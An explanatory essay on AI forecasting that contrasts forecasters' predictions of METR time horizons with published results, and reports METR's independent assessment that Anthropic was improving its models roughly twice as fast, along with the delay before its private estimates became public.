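A trend that speeds up can also surprise people, even without a sudden jump. Forecasts that assume the old rate fall further behind each month, as forecasts based on the pre-2012 ImageNet trend would have. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted how long a task the best model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

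The forecasters had expected the rise to take a little over eight months, but most of it came in under three weeks. However, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened. Most of the progress the forecasters were predicting had therefore already happened, but the measurement had not yet been published.

### What the builders could see

The gap between what AI builders and outsiders know is not new. A participant in the 2022 forecasting contests left out the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic shows much more clearly how large the gap can be.

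METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A year at that pace puts a company 0.9 years ahead of its old trend (range 0.5 to 1.8), even if no single model stands out.

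The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the pace of progress on messier work could differ.

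Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But developers don't always know what their own evidence means. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the removed material.

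Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring account in August, writing that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but suggested that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published both reports on 5 November, so people relying on public documents learned of the private estimate almost three months after Anthropic had written it down.
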